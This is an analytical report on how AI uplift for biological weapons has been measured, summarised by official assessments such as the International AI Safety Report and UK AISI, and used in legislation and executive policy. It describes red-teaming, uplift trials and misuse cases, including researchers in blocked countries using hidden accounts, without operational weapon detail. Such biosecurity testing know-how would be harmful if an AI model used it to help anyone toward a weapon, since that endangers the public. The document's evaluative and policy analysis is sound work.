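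In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the physician Céline Gounder asks whether Anthropic had caught a weapons programme. She quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who said the published information wasn't enough to tell. He would want to know the researchers' publication records, their institutions' affiliations and funding, and whether other evidence pointed to an active programme in their country. Using hidden accounts could be a sign of secrecy, he said, but it could also mean that scientists in blocked countries wanted the best tools available. Outsiders can't make these checks because Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries.

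The cases are good evidence that scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude use it for potentially dangerous research. They don't show how much Claude helped, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without it. In the one case where Anthropic estimated the effect, it judged the help limited and mostly clerical.

### What to look for in a story

A percentage for people who used AI means little without the percentage for people who did the same task without it. If a news story gives only one, the other may be in the study's abstract, which is usually free to read.

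News articles can include evidence that is much older than their publication date. The investigation of April 2026 drew on recent chats, Relman's test from the summer of 2025, and a demonstration that Esvelt had helped prepare for the White House in 2023. When a story refers only to "ChatGPT", readers can't tell which of several generations of models it means.

News organisations often use verbs such as "make", "build" and "create" to describe much smaller outcomes than those words suggest. Readers can check whether the people in a study answered questions, wrote a plan, or produced something in a laboratory that passed a test.

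The coverage also depended on what sources chose to share and with whom. Scientists who wanted stricter safeguards chose the chats they supplied, and the virology researchers chose which magazine got their study first. Anthropic selected its five cases and described them as the most notable, not as typical misuse. Ortutay reported that the company was also planning to sell shares to the public that autumn.

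## How have official scientific assessments summarised the evidence?

Official assessments have mostly agreed that AI models do very well on tests of biological knowledge, and that nobody knows how much this would help someone make a biological weapon. Where they differ, it is usually because they looked at different kinds of AI, stopped collecting evidence at different times, or had access to different tests. The detailed chapters are mostly careful, but people who read only the summaries often can't tell whether a claim comes from a written test, a trial with people, or a company's precautionary decision.

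The best-known assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May. The first full edition was *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) updated its findings that October. The second full edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

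The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The US commerce department reported on open-weight models in July 2024. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025.

| Assessment | AI covered | Evidence used | Main conclusion about biology |
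|---|---|---|---|
| US commerce department, July 2024 | Open-weight models | Published studies and public comments | Too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out |
| Bengio, January 2025 | Chatbots and specialised biological tools | Published work up to 5 December 2024 | Models can write detailed plans, but carrying them out is still hard |
| National Academies, March 2025 | Mainly specialised biological tools | Published research | Tools can help design toxins, but not a new virus |
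| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | Chatbots and specialised tools | Mainly work published during 2025 | AI "could soon" help users develop weapons |
| AISI, December 2025 | Mainly chatbots | Mostly its own unpublished tests | Models outscore experts, and non-experts write better protocols with them |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Chatbots and specialised tools | Work published before December 2025 | Evidence of real-world uplift is "mixed" |

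### How the international report's wording changed

The 75 experts who contributed to the interim report of May 2024 committed to citing only high-quality sources. They often avoided confident views because researchers did not yet agree on the risks of advanced AI.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 drew on OpenAI's test results for its o1 model and used much firmer language than before. It states that models "can now provide detailed, step-by-step plans" for making chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators had preferred o1's plans to those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time. They had preferred its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. According to the same chapter, earlier models had given no significant improvement over the internet.

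The o1 result compares a model's writing with experts' writing, so it doesn't measure uplift. Bengio overstated the evidence in concluding that it "suggests that general-purpose AI amplifies weapons risks by helping novices". The chapter notes that OpenAI had not assessed whether o1 was useful to novices, and that nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a model's help. It also states, citing a single source, that models let novices make plans faster than they could with the internet alone. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, the largest controlled comparison at the time, had found no gain in speed.

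The chapter also does not clearly distinguish answering questions from carrying out tasks. A chart shows that models' accuracy on questions about releasing a weapon rose from 15% with GPT-4o to 80% with o1, but the text describes the 80% as a success rate in "simulated" delivery tasks. Bengio does warn that the details of these tests were unavailable, so nobody could tell how well they captured the practical difficulties.

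The main text became more tentative in October 2025, when Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" and that the evidence was "limited and contested". They noted that many studies lacked peer review or independent replication. But in a box of key points a few pages earlier, they had stated as fact that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats", so someone who read only the box would not have known that this was a disputed forecast.

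The new evidence behind the October update included decisions by three developers to add safeguards and the virology test on which o3 outscored 94% of experts. Bengio and colleagues made clear that the developers' decisions were precautionary, so they added little evidence about the danger itself.

The February 2026 edition separates capability from uplift more clearly than the earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues write that models now match or exceed experts on many relevant benchmarks, but that "evidence of real-world uplift is mixed". They say earlier trials found "no or small, generally statistically insignificant effects", and add that those trials were small, quickly became outdated and may have had unrepresentative participants. This describes a null result better than RAND's newsletter did when it announced that models "do not increase" the risk. Bengio and colleagues also leave open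 whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise. A year earlier, when models were weaker, they had been more confident that AI helped novices.

None of the editions gives a numerical level of confidence for its conclusions about biology. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues do report one for cybersecurity, citing a British government forecast that AI will "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective by 2027 and explaining that this means a probability of 95% to 100%.

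### From a small trial to an executive summary

The International AI Safety Report marks a reference with an asterisk if an AI company published it, or if at least half the authors of a preprint work for AI companies. This is a useful warning, because the most important new evidence in both full editions came from developers' own tests. The January 2025 edition drew on OpenAI's results for o1, and the February 2026 edition on a trial in which Anthropic asked people to write attack plans with or without Claude Opus 4.

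That trial makes a good example of what happens to a finding as people summarise it.

| Where the finding appears | What it becomes | What has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own report | Plans written with the model scored 2.53 times as high, with 8 to 10 people per group and at least one critical failure in every plan | |
| The 2026 edition's main discussion of uplift | The models gave "substantial assistance in bioweapon acquisition proxy tasks" | The scores, the size of the groups and the failures |
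| The same chapter's list of updates | Studies and benchmarks suggest "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone" | Which results came from people and which from models working alone |
| Executive summary | Developers "could not exclude the possibility" that models would help novices | The trial, and the asterisk |

The first step in summarising the trial loses the most information. Bengio and colleagues call it a "real-world uplift study", their term for any systematic comparison of people with and without a model. Many readers will imagine people working in a laboratory, but the participants only wrote plans. The word "substantial" fairly describes the difference in scores but is misleading about how close anyone came to a workable plan.

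The list of updates restores some of the caution by adding that larger studies are needed. The executive summary is even more cautious, because it reports what the companies decided and makes no claim about the size of an effect. The press release, which the Australian news agency AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, kept the same wording about what testing could not rule out. In this case, the shortened account left out the evidence but did not exaggerate the finding.

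Bengio and colleagues summarise the virology test less well. They write that a model "outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols", but the test was a written one, and the model, o3, got more than half of it wrong. In the next sentence of the 2026 edition, they usefully warn that the effect on real risk is very uncertain. The closest statement in the executive summary is that models can provide "expert-level laboratory instructions", although the test didn't ask anyone to write instructions.

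### What the UK institute measured

AISI based its report mainly on its own tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. AISI states that the report is not a forecast or a full review of the literature. It doesn't name the models behind its biology results or publish its high-risk tasks. Before the report, AISI had shared its findings mainly with government and AI companies.

AISI reports that models now exceed its expert baseline in biology by up to 60%. That is relative to the experts' score of 38% on more than 280 open-ended questions, so the best model scored about 61% (38 × 1.6). The experts had doctorates or were "equivalent" professionals. AISI's example of an equivalent is someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who might know little about what goes wrong in a laboratory.

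AISI writes in its executive summary that models are up to 90% better than experts "at providing troubleshooting support for wet lab experiments". It later explains that this result comes from written questions, which AI models graded. The test did not involve supporting actual experiments. Experts scored 44%, so the best models scored about 83%.

AISI ran trials in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The whole interval is well above 1, so this is strong evidence of uplift in written work. The estimate is also close to the 4.16-fold increase in odds that Zhang and colleagues found two months later on a different set of computer-based problems.

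The passage that reports this result doesn't give the number of participants or either group's success rate, and without the rates readers can't tell how many more people succeeded. If 5% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 20% of the group with models did, or four times as many. If half of the internet group succeeded, about 82% of the group with models would have, or only 1.6 times as many. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* gave the figure as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability.

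Transformer also wrote that AISI had tested this capability in a real wet lab, but AISI describes a narrower test. It scored AI-written protocols out of ten, with anything under five missing an essential part, and then tried "select protocols" in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. The mistake is easy to make from AISI's own executive summary, which says that the accurate protocols "have since been proven feasible" without mentioning that only some were tried.

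AISI's statement about laboratory work is the hardest to interpret. AISI reported that novices with a chatbot could complete difficult laboratory tasks in its own unpublished studies, but it didn't report how novices without one did. That comparison matters because, in the trial by Hong and colleagues, four novices with a chatbot completed all the core tasks, and so did five with only the internet.

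AISI adds that participants who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or persistent and able people may have both used it more and done better in the lab. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in cell culture and found no significant link. AISI says it hopes to release more of its laboratory results. Until it does, its statement is only weak evidence of uplift.

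AISI also reported a weakness that attracted less attention. The models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases, but they struggled to design a complete piece of circular DNA, for example because they joined the parts in the wrong order. Eleven months later, Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad advice about combining DNA had contributed to the failures in the mid-2025 laboratory trial.

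The British government promoted the report with more confidence than its evidence on uplift allows. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it as "putting hard numbers behind a discussion often driven by speculation". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promises to "cut through hype and misinformation". The report does contain real numbers, and the AI Security Institute has no model of its own to sell, but outsiders can't check the most important figures, and the claim about novices in the laboratory came without any.

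### Why careful bodies reach different conclusions

Timing explains a lot. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025, so they missed AISI's report by a few weeks, even though AISI provides the international report's secretariat. They also mention a study of novices, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, that had not yet reported results. That was the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which came out the same month as the 2026 edition. Anyone who cites that edition as the current state of the evidence is leaving out the largest laboratory trial, the study by Zhang and colleagues and everything since. (A newer United Nations panel published a preliminary report on AI in July 2026, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites alongside the international one.)

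The January 2025 edition was similarly out of date when it appeared, because OpenAI announced early results for o3 after the writing had finished. Bengio added a note asking readers to consider the risk assessments with those results in mind.

The assessments also cover different technology. The National Academies concentrated on specialised tools that design proteins and other biological structures, and their committee concluded in March 2025 that no available tool could design a new virus. By the 2026 edition, researchers had used a biological model to generate a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Bengio and colleagues call this the first time AI has generated a design for a whole genome. The two statements don't conflict, given their dates. Neither is evidence about whether a chatbot helps a novice, although people often cite both when arguing about it.

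The international report covers chatbots and specialised tools in one chapter, so readers can easily misapply a finding about one to the other. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which 23% of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about 14% of the tools were both. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. These figures describe software that mostly requires training to use, and they are of little use for judging ChatGPT.

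The boundary between general-purpose chatbots and specialised biological tools is becoming less clear. Chatbots can now operate some specialised tools for people who couldn't use them unaided. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tested whether AI agents could recreate tools whose developers had withheld some of the details. If agents can do this reliably, reports on specialised tools will also have to consider general-purpose models.

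The commerce department had the narrower task of assessing what risk openly releasing a model's weights adds to the risks from closed models and existing technology. It recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for the time being. That judgement concerned one policy and relied on evidence from models that are now long superseded, and the department did not conclude that chatbots are no help with biological weapons.

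The assessments also differ in their access to secret evidence. AISI can use tests that developers and governments don't publish. The International AI Safety Report relies mostly on published work, and Bengio acknowledges that much of the relevant research is classified. Outsiders can check the report's sources more easily than AISI's, but it may be missing the most informative results.

The assessments also differ in how their conclusions are settled. A National Academies committee has to agree on its conclusions, which then go through outside peer review. AISI reports its own results. For the international report, a panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations gives technical feedback, but the writers decide how to use it and the chair has final responsibility. The report carries a disclaimer that its text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual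 contributor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the companies that reviewed drafts of the 2026 edition, which relies partly on their tests, but the writers were free to reject their comments.

The international report's conclusions are therefore a small team's judgement after a lot of criticism. It would be wrong to say that 30 governments, or all of the report's more than 100 experts, have endorsed it line by line. The conclusions are still valuable, because few other documents on this subject have had so many knowledgeable people looking for mistakes.

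### Too alarmed, or not alarmed enough?

In December 2024, just as the writing of the first full edition of the international report ended, Peppin and colleagues concluded that popular concerns about AI and biological risk were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". Three of them, Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, were also in the writing group for both full editions. The report's greater concern is partly due to newer evidence, rather than a lack of sceptics among its writers. The first edition included results for o1, while the newest chatbot in the review by Peppin and colleagues was Claude 3.

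Peppin and colleagues also wanted researchers to study the whole process of making and using a weapon. The international report partly does this, with a diagram in both full editions that shows the stages from planning to release and marks where chatbots and specialised tools might help. Bengio and colleagues accept that most tests cover one tool at a time and reveal little about a complete project, so nobody knows whether the tests overstate or understate the risk.

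The opposite complaint is that official reports rely too much on practical barriers. In October 2026, SecureBio researchers objected to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They were not writing about the international report, but their objection would apply to its January 2025 edition. Bengio wrote there that developing and using a biological weapon "still requires significant expertise, materials and skilled physical work", without distinguishing skills that take weeks to learn from those that take years. The 2026 edition instead reports that "some experts argue" the barriers remain significant. That wording is harder to fault, but policymakers can't tell from it how many experts think so or which barriers they mean.

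## How have legislators and governments used the evidence?

Legislators and governments have acted mostly on forecasts and precaution, and hardly at all on measurements of how much AI helps with biological weapons. Supporters of AI laws have usually cited expert warnings and demonstrations, while opponents have cited the lack of proof. Neither side has made much use of the controlled trials, even though RAND and OpenAI published theirs months before the main debate over California's first AI safety bill.

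### A box of test tubes

In the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector who led Gryphon Scientific, brought a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), they held ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe.

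Dance gives a different account in the New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, reporting that Kevin Esvelt questioned ChatGPT and filled the tubes, and that a colleague took the box to the White House. The two articles almost certainly describe the same box, and in either account the user was an expert who could tell good instructions from bad ones.

The demonstration showed that a chatbot from early 2023 could give a specialist accurate instructions, and that the specialist could get the materials. It couldn't show uplift, because nobody tried the same task with a search engine, and the pieces in the tubes were unassembled.

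The more important finding may have been that the materials could be obtained, which doesn't depend much on AI. Esvelt later told California legislators about another test, without mentioning a chatbot. In that test, 36 of 38 suppliers sent DNA fragments to a customer using a pseudonym, and the fragments together were enough to produce a dangerous virus.

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included rules on DNA synthesis. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes that the order's sections on capability tests, company reporting and federal data also singled out models that could help people develop biological weapons. The order followed the briefing, but that doesn't show that the box influenced it. RAND staff were also sending drafts to the White House that year.

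### Amodei's two to three years

Dario Amodei gave the best-known forecast to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said AI systems could fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable safeguards, they could supply "all the missing pieces" within two to three years.

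The forecast rested on Anthropic's unpublished red-teaming and on the general pace of AI progress. Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly 6-fold to 20-fold growth a year, or about 32-fold over two years at the lower rate and 8,000-fold over three years at the higher rate.

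Those figures describe what goes into a model, not how much it helps someone with biology. Amodei gave no way to estimate that help from the figures, so senators had to trust his judgement or accept his offer of a private briefing.

The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a version of the forecast that omits the condition about guardrails. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reports that senators of both parties expressed alarm.

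Amodei's prediction covered July 2025 to July 2026. He was right about the direction of progress, since by mid-2025 models were outscoring virologists on written tests and making novices far more accurate on computer-based problems. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that models were approaching and sometimes exceeding expert scores on tests of relevant knowledge, but could not do science on their own at an expert level. No public evidence shows that models can supply "all the missing pieces" to someone working in a laboratory.

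Amodei's forecast is otherwise hard to assess because he predicted a risk rather than an attack, and only if companies failed to add safeguards. The largest companies have since added some safeguards.

### Two sides of the SB 1047 debate

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models check whether their models could cause "critical harm", including mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

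California's SB 1047 was aimed at future AI models, covering those that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, roughly ten times as many as any model of the time. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. The analysis also quoted a think tank's argument that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean acting too late.

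An earlier draft counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to" the model, which is close to a definition of uplift. The committee replaced this with an exclusion for harms that involved publicly accessible information. It worried that under the old wording, the maker of a robot that stabbed people might escape the law because a person could have used a knife.

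The old wording was better for biology. Much of a chatbot's help may come from finding, combining and explaining public information. Read strictly, the new wording would have excluded that help even if a trial had shown that many more people succeeded with it. The committee called its solution "imperfect".

In an August letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. She cited a paper on open models and the commerce department's July report. She accurately described the report's advice not to restrict open models for now, but left out that the department hadn't ruled out restrictions.

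Later that month, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) objected to the bill's "lack of evidentiary basis" and asked for federal rules on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Neither letter mentions the RAND or OpenAI trials, which would have supported their case most directly, though both trials were too small to prove it.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that models were "rapidly approaching" a dangerous level of capability. He relied on the Bloomberg feature about the test tubes, including an unnamed expert's remark that the tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. He also cited Amodei's testimony and Esvelt's expectation that models would soon be able to create new pathogens. He didn't mention the trials either.

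Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He wrote that any such law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

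### What Esvelt told the committee

On 27 May 2025, the same committee, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, held a hearing on AI risks. According to its *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), Esvelt was to speak on a panel with Yoshua Bengio and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Esvelt's slides in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (2025) included chatbot answers from Gryphon Scientific's red-teaming. According to the slides, current models could give only "limited aid to most malicious actors", because the models made mistakes that few users could correct. Future models would enable more people to cause harm, and "substantial uplift" was likely within one to three years, a period ending in May 2028, if progress continued.

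Esvelt also covered the early studies, more carefully than most people who cite them. He noted that the 2023 hackathon had no internet-only comparison group, and that OpenAI's trial found no significant gain from GPT-4 but did not show that the groups were equivalent. These notes were in the extra slides at the end, so he may not have presented them.

The slides came eight months too late for SB 1047, but Wiener's letter had already brought Esvelt's views into that debate. Wiener passed on only Esvelt's forecast. His word "approaching" implied that models weren't yet dangerous, but he didn't say why they were still of limited use.

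The hearing could have informed SB 53, Wiener's narrower second attempt, which was then before the legislature. The committee analysed that bill in September 2025. The paragraph on biological weapons in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) relied on the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, which a critic had faulted two years earlier for having no comparison group, and used neither half of Esvelt's message.

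The choice is odd because the same analysis quotes advice that would have ruled it out. An expert group appointed by Newsom had told legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what people already accept from technologies such as search engines. An exercise without a search-only group can't measure that added risk. The analysis did attach the qualifier "at least in theory" to its claim that chatbots could help untrained people make weapons.

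Newsom's group had newer evidence to draw on. A California State Senate press release quotes its June 2025 report as saying that evidence of weapons risks from novices "has grown", even since its March draft. The group cited AI companies' own reports of "concerning capability jumps", which were better evidence of what the models could do than of how much they would help someone make a weapon.

### A law about disclosure

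California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incidents covered include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit such risks, and summarise the results when they release a model, but they choose their own tests and danger thresholds.

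Several provisions relate to accusations of hype, understatement and excessive secrecy. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If it redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules would be useful whether uplift is large or small.

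Enforcement is weaker than in earlier drafts. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also added an exemption for information that is publicly available in "substantially similar" form. The exemption would probably cover a general protocol but not advice on why a particular person's experiment had failed, which is the kind of help the virology test was designed to measure.

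### New York, Brussels and Washington

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Among other causes, the definition covered biological weapons that a model had materially helped someone make or use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

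Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models should consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to making or using biological weapons. The code lists uplift studies as one way to assess this, but doesn't specify how much uplift is too much. It also endorses precaution where there isn't yet enough scientific data for a full assessment.

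In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. The plan cited no study for this warning. Its main remedy was to require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders and customers.

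The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* traces the requirement to check DNA orders back through Trump's 2025 order to Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked. Both administrations supported these checks, though they disagreed about much of AI policy. The AI Action Plan went further by calling for enforcement instead of voluntary assurances from suppliers.

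In July 2026, the White House published a policy on high-risk biological research. According to Nextgov, it sets up a group of federal agencies to monitor biological research that uses AI, but does not ban funding for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the White House had removed all the staff from its pandemic preparedness office, which it revived that spring during an outbreak in Africa, and that a health security unit at the National Security Council had closed. If the administration took its own warning about AI seriously, it would have needed those staff even if chatbots turned out to add no risk.

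### The appeal of June 2026

In June 2026, executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft asked Congress for action, mainly a law requiring suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which many did only voluntarily (Williams, 2026, *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*). The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, already before Congress, would require suppliers to check customers and orders and keep records for investigators. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, lists the appeal alongside a White House executive order on AI from the same week.

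The executives seem to have worded their claim carefully. Nextgov quotes a warning, apparently from their letter, of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". This forecast fits the mixed trial results better than the headline on Williams's article does.

The screening rule would bind DNA suppliers, not the AI companies that signed. It would not affect their open-weight rivals either, so it is poor evidence for the regulatory-capture charge. It also doesn't prove that the signers would accept costly rules themselves.

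The case for screening is stronger than the case for most AI rules because it doesn't depend on how much chatbots help. Screening would obstruct someone who learned from a textbook just as much as someone who learned from a chatbot. But the United States still had no overarching biosecurity law when the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reviewed the subject later in 2026. The main rules with legal penalties covered only certain listed agents and toxins.

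Anthropic's report on misuse that September renewed the pressure on Congress. In a post reported by Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar said the country was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction "voluntarily", and he called for a ban on catastrophic uses of AI. Making a biological weapon is already a federal crime, so a ban on that use would add little unless it also put duties on developers. Anthropic had said that its cases were not evidence of imminent threats. That doesn't weaken Casar's point about voluntary safeguards, but it makes the report weaker support for urgency than his post suggested.

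In a survey published the same month, Bettelheim and Owens reported that 70% of more than 100 national security experts believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, "or will within two to three years". That figure includes forecasts, which are easily mistaken for findings, and a legislator can't tell from it how many of the experts thought the risk had already risen.

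### Should governments wait for the trials?

None of the main policies requires anyone to show a particular amount of uplift before it applies.

| Policy or proposal | Main demand | Basis for the biological part |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Safety checks, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Forecasts about models that did not yet exist |
| SB 53, 2025 | Published risk assessments | A 2023 classroom exercise and companies' own reports |
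| RAISE Act, 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Precaution about severe harm |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Risk assessment and safeguards | Precaution, stated as a principle |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Screening of DNA orders | A warning about what AI could do |
| Appeal to Congress, 2026 | Screening of DNA and RNA orders | A forecast that knowledge barriers may erode |

One argument for acting before trials show an effect is that legislation takes time. Wiener published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023, and its much weaker successor became law two years later. A legislature that started work only after Amodei's forecast came true could easily have been two years late. Trials are also slow, and the models in the first large laboratory trial were out of date when its results appeared. Another argument is that mistakes can be permanent, because nobody can recall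 an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

It would also be odd for a government to act only on statistically significant results. A trial with a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling will usually miss it, so the government could fail to act on a real effect because its evidence was too weak.

The first argument against precaution is that it can be badly targeted. SB 1047 and SB 53 both identify the most advanced models by computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of what a model can do in biology. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 about small, specialised models also applies to SB 53, which he signed. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that strict rules would push developers towards closed models and entrench the largest companies, harms that would be real even if the feared attack never became possible.

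Forecasts are also hard to disprove. If the predicted danger does not appear, supporters can always say that it will come with the next model or that safeguards prevented it. Both may be true, but legislators who base a law on these claims have no obvious point at which they should admit they were wrong.

How much evidence a government needs should depend on what it plans to do. Screening DNA orders and requiring companies to publish their test results impose a small burden compared with the possible harm, and both are easy to reverse. Screening also works against attackers who don't use AI, and published test results provide some of the evidence that legislators lack. Banning the release of a class of models would burden legitimate users much more, and neither a 2023 classroom exercise nor a company's inability to rule out danger is enough to justify it. The better argument for such a ban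 is that release can't be undone, but a legislature would still need evidence about those models.

California has made a small start on tying its law to evidence. From January 2027, its technology department must review recent developments every year and advise legislators on whether SB 53 should cover different models or developers. The department could make that review much more useful by saying beforehand which trial results would lead it to recommend stricter or looser rules.
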